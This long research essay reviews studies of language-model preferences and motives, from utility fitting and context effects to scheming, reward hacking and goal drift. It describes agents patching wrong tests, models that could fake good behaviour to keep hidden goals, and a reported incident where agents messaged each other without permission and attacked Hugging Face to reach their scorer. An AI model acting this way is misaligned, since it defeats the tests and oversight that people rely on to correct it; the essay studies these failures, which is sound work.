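The rival view is that these measurements reflect a stance the model adopts for a particular task. Its pretraining text came from journalists, students and anonymous posters with different values, and to predict all of them well, a model has to switch between their outlooks. Such a stance could be coherent within one task and still change with the next, so coherence alone doesn't show which view is right.

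### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known case for a single set of values. They turn choices into scores with a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To choose between two outcomes, the imagined chooser draws a value from each curve and takes the higher one, so

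P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is 1, and Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should choose x in 79% of trials. If both standard deviations doubled, the figure would fall to about 66%. Fitting means adjusting all the means and standard deviations until the observed choices are as probable as possible.

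An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that the model values as much as a given amount of another. To estimate it, Mazeika and colleagues ask about different quantities of each good X and fit a curve:

U(N units of X) = a ln(N) + b

Suppose the utility of saving N lives in a country is a ln(N) + b, where a is 0.5 for two countries, and b is 1.15 for the first and 0 for the second. Saving one life in the first country has a utility of 1.15. The second country reaches that utility when 0.5 ln(N) = 1.15, which gives N = e^2.3, so the exchange rate is about ten lives in the second country to one in the first.

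At that exchange rate, if every standard deviation is 1, the model would choose one life in the first country over one in the second in only 79% of trials. If a were 1 instead of 0.5, the same 79% would give an exchange rate of about three to one. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a weak response to the number of lives as well as from a strong preference between groups.

### The case for one value system

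Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models to say which of two outcomes they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes produced a circular preference (A over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with 25% for random choices. A single utility score for each outcome also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. The utility that larger models assigned to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data.

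GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives and one atheist life at ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, can test whether a model's utilities guide more than its A/B answers. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance, but the utilities leave many answers unexplained.

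Mazeika and colleagues checked the robustness of GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's preferences by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the wording, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes. In every version, however, the model's task was still to say which outcome it preferred. Even the software logs only came before the question and gave the model no reason to answer it differently.

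### The same choice inside five tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, by Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, varies the task the model is given. The model has to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a personal video), and must choose between two options to do so. The first line of the prompt names the task, and a line after the options instructs the model to reason within it. The model can write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. A fifth, "neutral" version contains only the question.

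The first experiment revisits the audit of places by Kerche and colleagues, using 15 countries and six questions. Four of the questions are matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two have a factual basis: which country is more democratic, and which has the higher life expectancy. Each of five models answered every question about every pair of countries 20 times for each combination of country order and context. Across this experiment and a second one on utilities, the models made more than 1.2 million choices.

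Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. On Llama-3.3-70B, they also tested the effects of paraphrasing the prompt and changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). At the threshold they used, about 5% of comparisons would look significant by chance, so temperature had no visible effect. The paraphrasing figure rests on few comparisons, but the gap between 10% and 37% is too wide for the small sample to explain.

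Answers to factual questions were steadier, shifting significantly in 31% of comparisons, compared with 40% for matters of taste. Much of the 31% came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers shifted in 14 of 20 factual comparisons. The other four models' answers shifted in 17 of 80. The factual shifts were also mostly small. The gap in average rank between countries of the Global North and Global South moved by only 0.4 places on factual questions, compared with 1.9 on matters of taste.

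The second experiment used 50 outcomes from six domains: human life, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own survival. The broad order hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. This is expected, since the outcomes range from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. World events were the most stable domain, while the order of outcomes within human life was among the least stable.

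These local changes can affect high-stakes preferences. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate more simply than Mazeika and colleagues do. They give "no change" a utility of 0 and divide one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose, under the neutral question, saving a life has a utility of 3.0 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, so the ratio is 2. If the utilities are 2.4 and 3.0 with the Reddit post, the ratio is 0.8. The exchange rate has shifted by a factor of 2.5, and the model now usually chooses the money.

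For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two contexts, the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

| Model | Context comparisons with a significant shift (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33× |
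| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68× |

The exchange rates deserve more caution than the rankings. A ratio becomes unstable when the outcome in the denominator is worth almost the same as no change, which probably explains why some pairs shifted more than thirtyfold. The paraphrasing and temperature tests covered only the country questions, so they don't show how much rewording a prompt would change an exchange rate. Trhlik and colleagues report that the rate between money and a human life varies by a factor of 1.89, and conclude that the price of a life can nearly double. That follows only if utility rises in proportion to money. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, as in the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the price in dollars could change by much more.

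The smallest model was the least sensitive to context, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern could be consistent with the finding that larger models are more coherent. A more capable model may be better both at keeping to one ranking within a task and at noticing that the task has changed.

### Why the bare question is also a context

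Trhlik and colleagues found little support for treating the neutral question as the true measurement and the other four contexts as distortions. Under the neutral question, models wrote in a formal, heavily hedged style close to that of a school essay. In the utility experiment, only the Reddit rankings differed more from the rest than the neutral rankings did. If the neutral question revealed an underlying preference that each task pushed in its own direction, one might expect its rankings to lie near the middle.

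Compared with its own average, every model moved towards the Global North under the neutral question and towards the Global South in the vlog script. On matters of taste, three of the five models favoured the Global South overall. The Northern bias that Kerche and colleagues found with bare questions may therefore be partly due to how they asked, although Trhlik and colleagues did not test the same model.

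It is reasonable for a model's preferences to vary somewhat with context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model chose a premium product more than twice as often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested buying for practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. People respond to these cues too, and someone buying a treat has a reason to spend more.

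A defender of stable values could build on this by including the circumstances in the outcome, so that "a premium product as a treat" and "a premium product for everyday use" each get their own utility. This preserves coherence, but an outcome's utility in one context would no longer predict its utility in others, and prediction was the main reason for wanting a single scale.

### Whose opinion is in the vlog script?

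A model writing a vlog may express the opinion that suits a vlog, as a speechwriter writes opinions for a politician. Its own preference, if it has one, might not have changed. The prompts in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* make this explanation plausible because they tell the model to reason within the task. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preference from a change in what the model infers the user expects. The difference hardly matters to someone reading the finished script, but it matters a lot for predicting what the same model would do as an agent in the same setting.

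An experiment could separate the two by asking the model, in each context, to make the choice for the script, predict what a typical vlogger would choose, and make a related decision that never appears in the script, such as which of two charities receives a donation. If the model is only reproducing an opinion typical of the genre, its choice for the script should match its prediction, and it should pick the same charity in every context. If the context changes the model's preference, its choice of charity should change too.

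The closest existing evidence on whether a model keeps the same preferences across contexts comes from tasks where the user has asked it to leave its preferences out. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had models rate 100 weekend activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user described a group of friends who couldn't agree on which of two activities to do and asked the model to pick one completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

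Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of randomness lowered the correlation only to 0.53. The model often read the time before deciding which digits would favour which activity. A coin-flipping tool lowered the correlation to 0.14, perhaps because assigning heads to the first option is such an obvious rule that it leaves little room for adjustment.

These picks are hard to explain as the opinion of a genre, since the user hadn't asked for an opinion. They could still reflect a judgement about what would be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues tested this by having the models rate each activity for the user's welfare. The preference ratings usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out the welfare explanation.

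In the same study, a user told models that a donation to a good cause depended on whether their estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes fell above or below a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that triggered the donation, so at least some measured preferences carry over from one task to another. Nobody has run the same test on the rankings of countries and lives, so those may behave differently.

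### Stated preferences and actions

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their actions show. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they give in answer to general questions with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues, who required 20 models to carry out the tasks the models chose, object that a model deciding what to do about an imaginary trolley is still only describing a choice. By that standard, most of the evidence from Mazeika and colleagues and from Trhlik and colleagues also concerns stated preferences.

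Models' preferences remained orderly when they had to do the work. Wang and colleagues found that models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. This feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points, enough that it would win only about one in seven comparisons with an otherwise equal question. More capable models' choices formed fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues also found. But each model chose from the same kind of options throughout, so this result is better evidence that preferences are coherent than that they are stable across contexts.

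In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to separate conversations. They ranked 72 entities by asking five models which ones they preferred, then had a simulated user ask which of two entities should receive a donation. Rankings based on the donation advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original rankings. Models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low. However, the donation question is very close to the original one, and its wording acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

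The link was weaker when the preference had to affect the quality of a model's work. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, with accuracy rising from 88.9% to 89.5% in the clearer case. Two others showed no relationship, and one tended in the opposite direction. On longer tasks that required tools, the experiment detected no effect, but it was too small to find a weak one.

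Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a larger test. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Each model wrote its entries in pairs, one for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Judges who couldn't see the outcomes preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

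The models could write better, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well. Consequences could also affect quality, since entries that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no stated consequence. The null result is therefore good evidence that these rankings don't work as incentives for writing. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, the rankings still included some of the unequal valuations of lives found earlier, such as placing atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

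Together with the donation results, this suggests that a model's ranking predicts what it will pick or recommend much better than it predicts how hard it will work. However, Betley and colleagues found in an exploratory test that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is a small piece of evidence against this difference.

Preferences also transfer only partly to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to answers to direct questions to predict the final round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally when they could divide it as they liked, but that hiding the social side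 of the situation changed their choices.

Researchers can also infer a model's preferences without asking about them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various facts are and what it would decide, then calculate how bad each possible outcome would have to be for those decisions to be the best ones. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as only moderate coherence, less than the near-absence of cycles in A/B questions would suggest.

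### Goals inherited from a transcript

The experiments so far mostly use short prompts. On a long task, an agent builds up a record of its earlier actions, which becomes part of the context for its next action. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this record shows somebody pursuing the wrong goal.

In their simulation, the system prompt tells an agent to maximise a fund's profits, while messages and news press it to buy shares in low-emission companies. The two goals require different shares. Drift is

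0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total money

which is 0 if the agent follows its instructions completely and 1 if it does the opposite. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted under the pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift.

Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps and gave its transcript to a newer model to continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure on their own, but here they continued to stray from the original goal. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the original goal.

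In a variant, the agent had to pursue low emissions first and switch to profit at a set point. Most models that took over after the switch recognised the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but left the old investments in place. Suppose such a model inherits $100 million in the wrong shares, then receives $25 million and invests all of it correctly. Its drift is still 0.5 − 0.5 × (25 − 100)/125, or 0.8. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered the whole budget, but it looks more like a failure to sell investments the model had inherited than the adoption of a new goal.

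A model's history within a task can also affect which goal it pursues. When the system prompt changed after 15 steps from demanding profit to demanding low emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Weak obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain the pattern well. Menon and colleagues gave the models a user message that contradicted the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models resisted drift better in several settings, even though they usually followed the user. A model may prioritize the system prompt when instructions conflict and still continue the behavior already in its context.

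Mazeika and colleagues placed long software logs before their questions and found no such effect, but the logs contained no choices for a model to continue. The drift experiments tested goals assigned by a prompt, so they don't show that a transcript can change a model's ranking of countries or lives. The size of the effect also depends on the setting. A second simulation, in which agents prioritized patients in an emergency room, gave noticeably different results from the stock-trading one.

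## What kinds of motive could explain the same training behaviour?

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning and rewards it for the share of automatic tests its code passes. In one task, the agent must write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Ten tests check the function, but one wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. The agent writes correct code, then adds a line that answers "yes" for 1900. The code now passes all ten tests, so training makes this sort of patch more likely next time.

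The agent may have added the line because it aims for a high score, or only because it has a habit of patching whatever fails. It may be imitating a programmer who cuts corners, or it may have taken the test as a sign that the developers wanted 1900 to count. It may even have a goal unrelated to programming and need good scores so that training doesn't change that goal. The code and the reward are the same in every case. The motives lead to different behaviour only in some situations, for example when a user supplies no tests or asks for code without such patches.

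"Motive" here means a tendency to favour actions that the system predicts will lead to some outcome. Like "preference", the word implies nothing about feelings.

### Motives that keep themselves in place

The behavioural selection model is a December 2025 framework for identifying which computations inside a network, called cognitive patterns, would cause their own survival. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions, so a pattern that reliably leads to reward gains influence over the system's later behaviour.

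One way to put a number on that influence is to disable the pattern and see how much the system's choices change. Suppose the coding agent patches a wrong test 80% of the time, and 20% of the time with the pattern disabled. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, is then

0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.83

It would be 0 if disabling the pattern changed nothing. The model's proponents offer this only as an illustration, because the available ways of disabling part of a network may not isolate anything meaningful.

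Training selects the coding agent's behaviour through a chain of causes. When its code passes the tests, the reward rises and strengthens the patterns that produced the code. Those patterns then influence how the agent acts in deployment, which affects the world. The agent can aim at any link in this chain and still write code that passes the tests.

A fitness-seeker aims for reward, or for the influence that reward brings. A schemer aims for something that influence would help it achieve, such as a world with more paperclips (the standard example of an arbitrary goal), and seeks reward now so that it remains influential later. A kludge is a bundle of motives aimed at things that lead to reward, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model, and each motive may be active only in certain contexts.

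An agent that only wants correct code would leave 1900 alone, pass nine tests and earn a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. The faulty test therefore selects against the motive the developers intended. If the tests were all correct and covered everything that mattered, the intended motive would lead to the same reward as the others.

A motive can survive training even if its goal plays no part in how behaviour is reinforced. For example, an agent might care about the score recorded in a log file that has no effect on training. Passing tests raises both the logged score and the reward, so training favours this agent unless it finds a way to raise the logged score without raising the reward.

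The table gives rough predictions of how the coding agent would behave in three situations that help distinguish between the possible motives. In the third, developers credibly offer it a high reward for writing useless code.

| Motive | A task without tests | Developers say that patches are unwanted | A reward for useless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Guesses how someone might score the work | Stops if patches would now cost it reward | Accepts |
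| Scheming | Works well while that keeps it in use | Stops, at least while developers can see | Refuses if accepting would expose it |
| Kludge of proxies | Follows other habits, such as making code look thorough | May continue out of habit | Depends on the habits |
| Wrong belief about what developers want | Tries to write working code | Stops | Accepts if it thinks developers want this |

The reward-seeker's behaviour is uncertain when nobody is scoring it, but it may act as though it were still in training, which would make it fairly predictable. A fitness-seeker that cares about its future influence instead of its current reward would probably turn down the last offer, because developers would retrain an agent that accepted. Scheming is the most worrying case, since long-term power helps with almost any long-term goal and a scheming agent has a reason to behave well until it can get that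 power.

### Which of these motives is likely?

Several motives can earn the maximum reward, so the prediction also depends on which ones a network learns easily. A general motive, such as seeking reward, has an advantage whenever training introduces a new kind of task. If the agent has no habit that fits the task but can work out what would earn reward, an existing tendency to seek reward will lead it to the right action, and training will strengthen that tendency. This advantage disappears if developers use only a handful of reward functions, because one proxy for each would then be enough. Training may also favour habits because they require shorter computations than working out how the current score serves a long-term plan.

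Another argument for expecting scheming is that a great many long-term goals would give an agent a reason to scheme, while far fewer motives amount to seeking reward. This difference matters little unless networks are about equally likely to learn each goal, and the classifier and maze experiments give little reason to expect that.

Training also doesn't try every behaviour that could earn reward. If the coding agent never patches a wrong test, training can't reinforce patching, and the agent may finish with the intended motive even though another would have scored higher. The model's proponents expect many current systems to stay closer to their pretraining in this way than the reward alone would suggest.

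Developers add another round of selection when they test a model before release. A reward-seeker that accepts reward for useless code would fail such a test. A schemer has a reason to pass, though it might misjudge which situations are tests. Testing could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers, the harder problem, particularly if developers keep retraining until the test results look good.

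The model's proponents concede that it leaves out some important influences. An agent might reflect on its motives and revise them, which they say could matter more than anything in the model. Agents that share memories or messages could spread ideas among themselves, as people do through culture. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could also change its motives, so any prediction of them would have to be for a specific time. The model also fits poorly if each step of training depends heavily on earlier ones. For example, an agent punished early for one crude patch might never try a subtler one that would have been rewarded.

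So far the argument is mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Such measurements could show that faulty tests made patching more common, but explaining why an agent patches would take further evidence, because several motives can each produce the same trait.

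### Reward as a shaper of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained on reward does not necessarily want reward. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the computations that recognise trash, move towards it and put it away. This can happen without the network representing the reward, let alone valuing it.

The simplest form of policy-gradient training shows why. After each action, the weights θ change by an amount proportional to

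R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. The reward only sets the size of the step, and the network needn't receive it as an input. When the coding agent passes all ten tests, the update makes the patch more likely in similar situations, whatever computation produced it.

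On this view, the agent most likely patches failing tests when it sees them and otherwise writes ordinary code, without looking for other ways to raise its score. The maze network's pull towards the cheese varied with distance, which makes it look more like a set of learned influences of this kind than a system pursuing reward.

A contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that even this kind of training can produce reward-seeking through meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. Suppose an agent plays games of ten pulls on two levers. In each game, one lever, chosen at random, always pays 1 and the other pays nothing. Always pulling the left lever earns an average of 5 per game. A policy that tries the left lever and switches if it gets nothing earns 10 in half of the games and 9 in the other half, an average of 9.5. Training will favour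 the second policy, which uses the reward it observes to decide what to do next.

Coding agents are often in a similar position. They run tests, read the results and try again, and no fixed habit works well across thousands of different projects. Turner's argument therefore shows that training on reward doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, but it can't rule reward-seeking out. The behavioural selection model is compatible with Turner's mechanism, because it treats reward-seeking as one of the patterns of thinking that training might reinforce, and one that would be useful in many situations.

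### A character learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that before reinforcement learning begins, pretraining has taught a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some grasp of what the people in it believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, present this as a useful way of thinking that others had already proposed.

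The model's prediction depends on what kind of person would give a particular answer to a particular prompt. In a strict version, training works like Bayes' rule. Suppose the language model initially treats the Assistant as a careful programmer with a probability of 90% and as a corner-cutter with a probability of 10%. A careful programmer would patch the test for 1900 in 5% of cases, and a corner-cutter in 60%. After one patch, the probability of a corner-cutter is

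(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

If the prompt had asked for code that passes every test, including incorrect tests, both characters might have added the patch 90% of the time. The patch would then not be evidence of character, so the probability would stay at 10%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why inoculation prompting works. They think the strict version of it is too strong, but they expect training to push the Assistant in the direction it predicts.

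The persona model therefore predicts more spillover than the habit account. An agent that has become a corner-cutter should also skip steps in tasks without tests, and perhaps overstate how well its code works. Emergent misalignment fits this prediction because it spreads from insecure code to other subjects. But it also depends on cues from the training data, which fits less well unless the model has learned to play different characters in different contexts.

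Other evidence comes from behaviour that nobody had reason to reward. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers wrote the opening words of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, and Claude Opus 4 continued it by naming the goal as making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but paperclips are a familiar theme in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o in which the internal feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

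The persona model matters most for safety if it is complete, that is, if someone who understood the Assistant's character could predict everything the system does. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it is. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to draw on. In language models, reusing characters is probably easier than building something new, since the training tasks are mostly conversations that a person could have had. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona model becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could in future.

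They also describe a possibility between a complete persona and an independent goal, in which the network learns when to switch characters. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would be telling the truth as far as it knew, so the deception would be in the switch. A coding agent could similarly switch to a programmer who sincerely believes that tests define the task.

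An experiment with coin tosses shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tended to choose if a coin landed one way and a task it tended to avoid if the coin landed the other way. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. In one version, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions, while the network before post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances.

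The Assistant wasn't speaking in this experiment, so its preferences must affect more than its own lines. The network itself might have acquired the preferences, or other characters might have picup the Assistant's traits. The network might also have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The coin toss results fit all three explanations.

### Sugar, sweeteners and natural selection

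Evolution is a precedent for training that produces motives different from what it selects for. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants. It produced people who like sweet food, because sweetness was a good sign of calories where their ancestors lived. People now make sweeteners that taste sweet without the calories. Many also use contraception, even though they know how natural selection works.

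Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its strongest form, the argument has two parts. First, selecting a system for its results can give it a taste for things that used to accompany those results. Second, greater intelligence needn't correct that taste, and can make it easier to satisfy without meeting the original criterion. For the coding agent, the equivalent of a sweetener would be a test that always passes. An agent with a taste for passing tests might write such tests as soon as users let it choose which tests to run. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a far more capable AI would probably pursue strange goals that leave no room for people.

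Natural selection is an imperfect analogy for gradient descent because it never adjusts a brain directly. It selects genes, which build a brain that then learns over a lifetime. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce the behaviour, so it has much finer control, and learning within a lifetime may be the closer comparison. But even with this finer control, training produced a coin agent that ran past the coin.

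Developers also have foresight, which evolution lacks. They can guess that an agent may come to care about tests, remove the tests to see what happens, and train it again. This helps with failures that developers can anticipate and detect, but less with motives that appear only in situations they can't safely create, or with agents that recognise that they are being checked.

The difference in available concepts seems to me the most important, and it cuts both ways.

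Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them care about it. A language model, however, has read a great deal about what people want from software before post-training begins, so training could attach a motive to "write what the user needs". People's tastes formed before they had the concept of fitness, so the fact that people today understand evolution without adopting fitness as their goal is a weaker objection than it appears. But the model has also read about rewards, tests and scoring, and training could just as well attach a motive to those concepts.

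People's motives also vary widely. Some people want children and others don't, and much of what people pursue comes from culture, not directly from natural selection. Human evolution is therefore much stronger evidence that selection can produce proxies than it is for any forecast of which proxies an AI will have or how harmful they will be.

### Agents that wanted to understand their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined their messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete as intended.

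METR estimates that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the automatic scorer or get its source code, and that roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two groups are hard to separate, since an agent could look at other attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them.

In the agents' situation, some motives that usually go together would have led to different actions. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct final answer to any of their tasks, and they could have stopped there if they wanted only the answer. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they kept looking for a way to pass. If they had wanted to do the task as intended, they would have reported that it was impossible. Their continued search for a way to pass therefore suggests that they were pursuing the score.

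This does not show that they valued reward. They could have learned "get a passing verdict" from many tasks with automatic scorers, as one proxy in a kludge of motives. Many agents also joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful to share.

A simple desire for personal reward does not explain well how the agents treated one another. They usually shared what they found even when this did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments for the group that put their own scores at risk. Several of the agents that took this risk had already concluded that their chances of success were close to zero, so they had little to lose. Another agent abandoned an experiment after estimating that it posed a risk of more than 10% to its own task. The agents seem to have been motivated by both concern for their scores and loyalty to a team, and the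 loyalty could come from characters in the training text as easily as from reward.

The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so.

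The agents showed little sign of scheming against people. They often reasoned about getting past automatic checks, but only rarely and weakly about deceiving humans. The investigators warn that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that they could have missed rare cases. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased model. OpenAI deactivated that model after the incident, so the investigators could not test it in new situations to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

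### A model that considers its own training

Scheming requires a model to think about how its present actions will affect its later behaviour. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally does this without prompting. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, and noticed the reasoning while reading transcripts from standard tests that did not mention training or future models.

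GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. At other times it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training to keep those goals, and act on them afterwards.

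Suppose the coding agent declines to patch the wrong test because it doesn't want training to make it a corner-cutter. If it declines every time, there is never a patch for training to reward. But suppose it declines in 95% of attempts, earning 0.9, and patches in the other 5%, earning 1. Patching earns more than the average of 0.905, so training still shifts weight towards it. The agent therefore needs almost complete control over its behaviour already to protect its motive by refusing. Otherwise it would have to patch the test for strategic reasons, as a schemer would.

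Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning from elaborate speculation about scoring and reward. If so, it was at least initially an outgrowth of reward-seeking. Under the persona model, it could instead come from pretraining text, which contains many discussions of AI systems that try to protect their goals from training. The final model's transcripts aren't enough to determine the source, which is one reason to examine such reasoning throughout training, as Højmark and Newman recommend.

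### What written reasoning can establish

A model's written reasoning is good evidence of which considerations it can raise, but weaker evidence of which ones caused its action. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that wrongly rejected correct sums, concluded in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct and then began its answer with "No". A consideration can also affect a choice without appearing in the model's explanation. The graders that favoured recent texts, for example, never mentioned the dates when explaining their choices.

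A model's written reasoning may also follow a familiar story. Researchers wrote the start of a thought saying that Claude Opus 4 had a secret goal, and the model completed it with paperclips. This doesn't show that it had been working towards paperclips all along. GLM-5.3's reasoning is better evidence because nobody prompted it, but a model could still repeat ideas about training that have little effect on what it does.

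A model's motives are also harder to identify when it reasons about how it will be scored. OpenAI found that, late in reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, one of its models sometimes speculated so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in training or in a test of its alignment. A model may also recognise such a test but be wrong about what it rewards. An action that looks like disobedience could then be a mistaken attempt to do what the test rewards.

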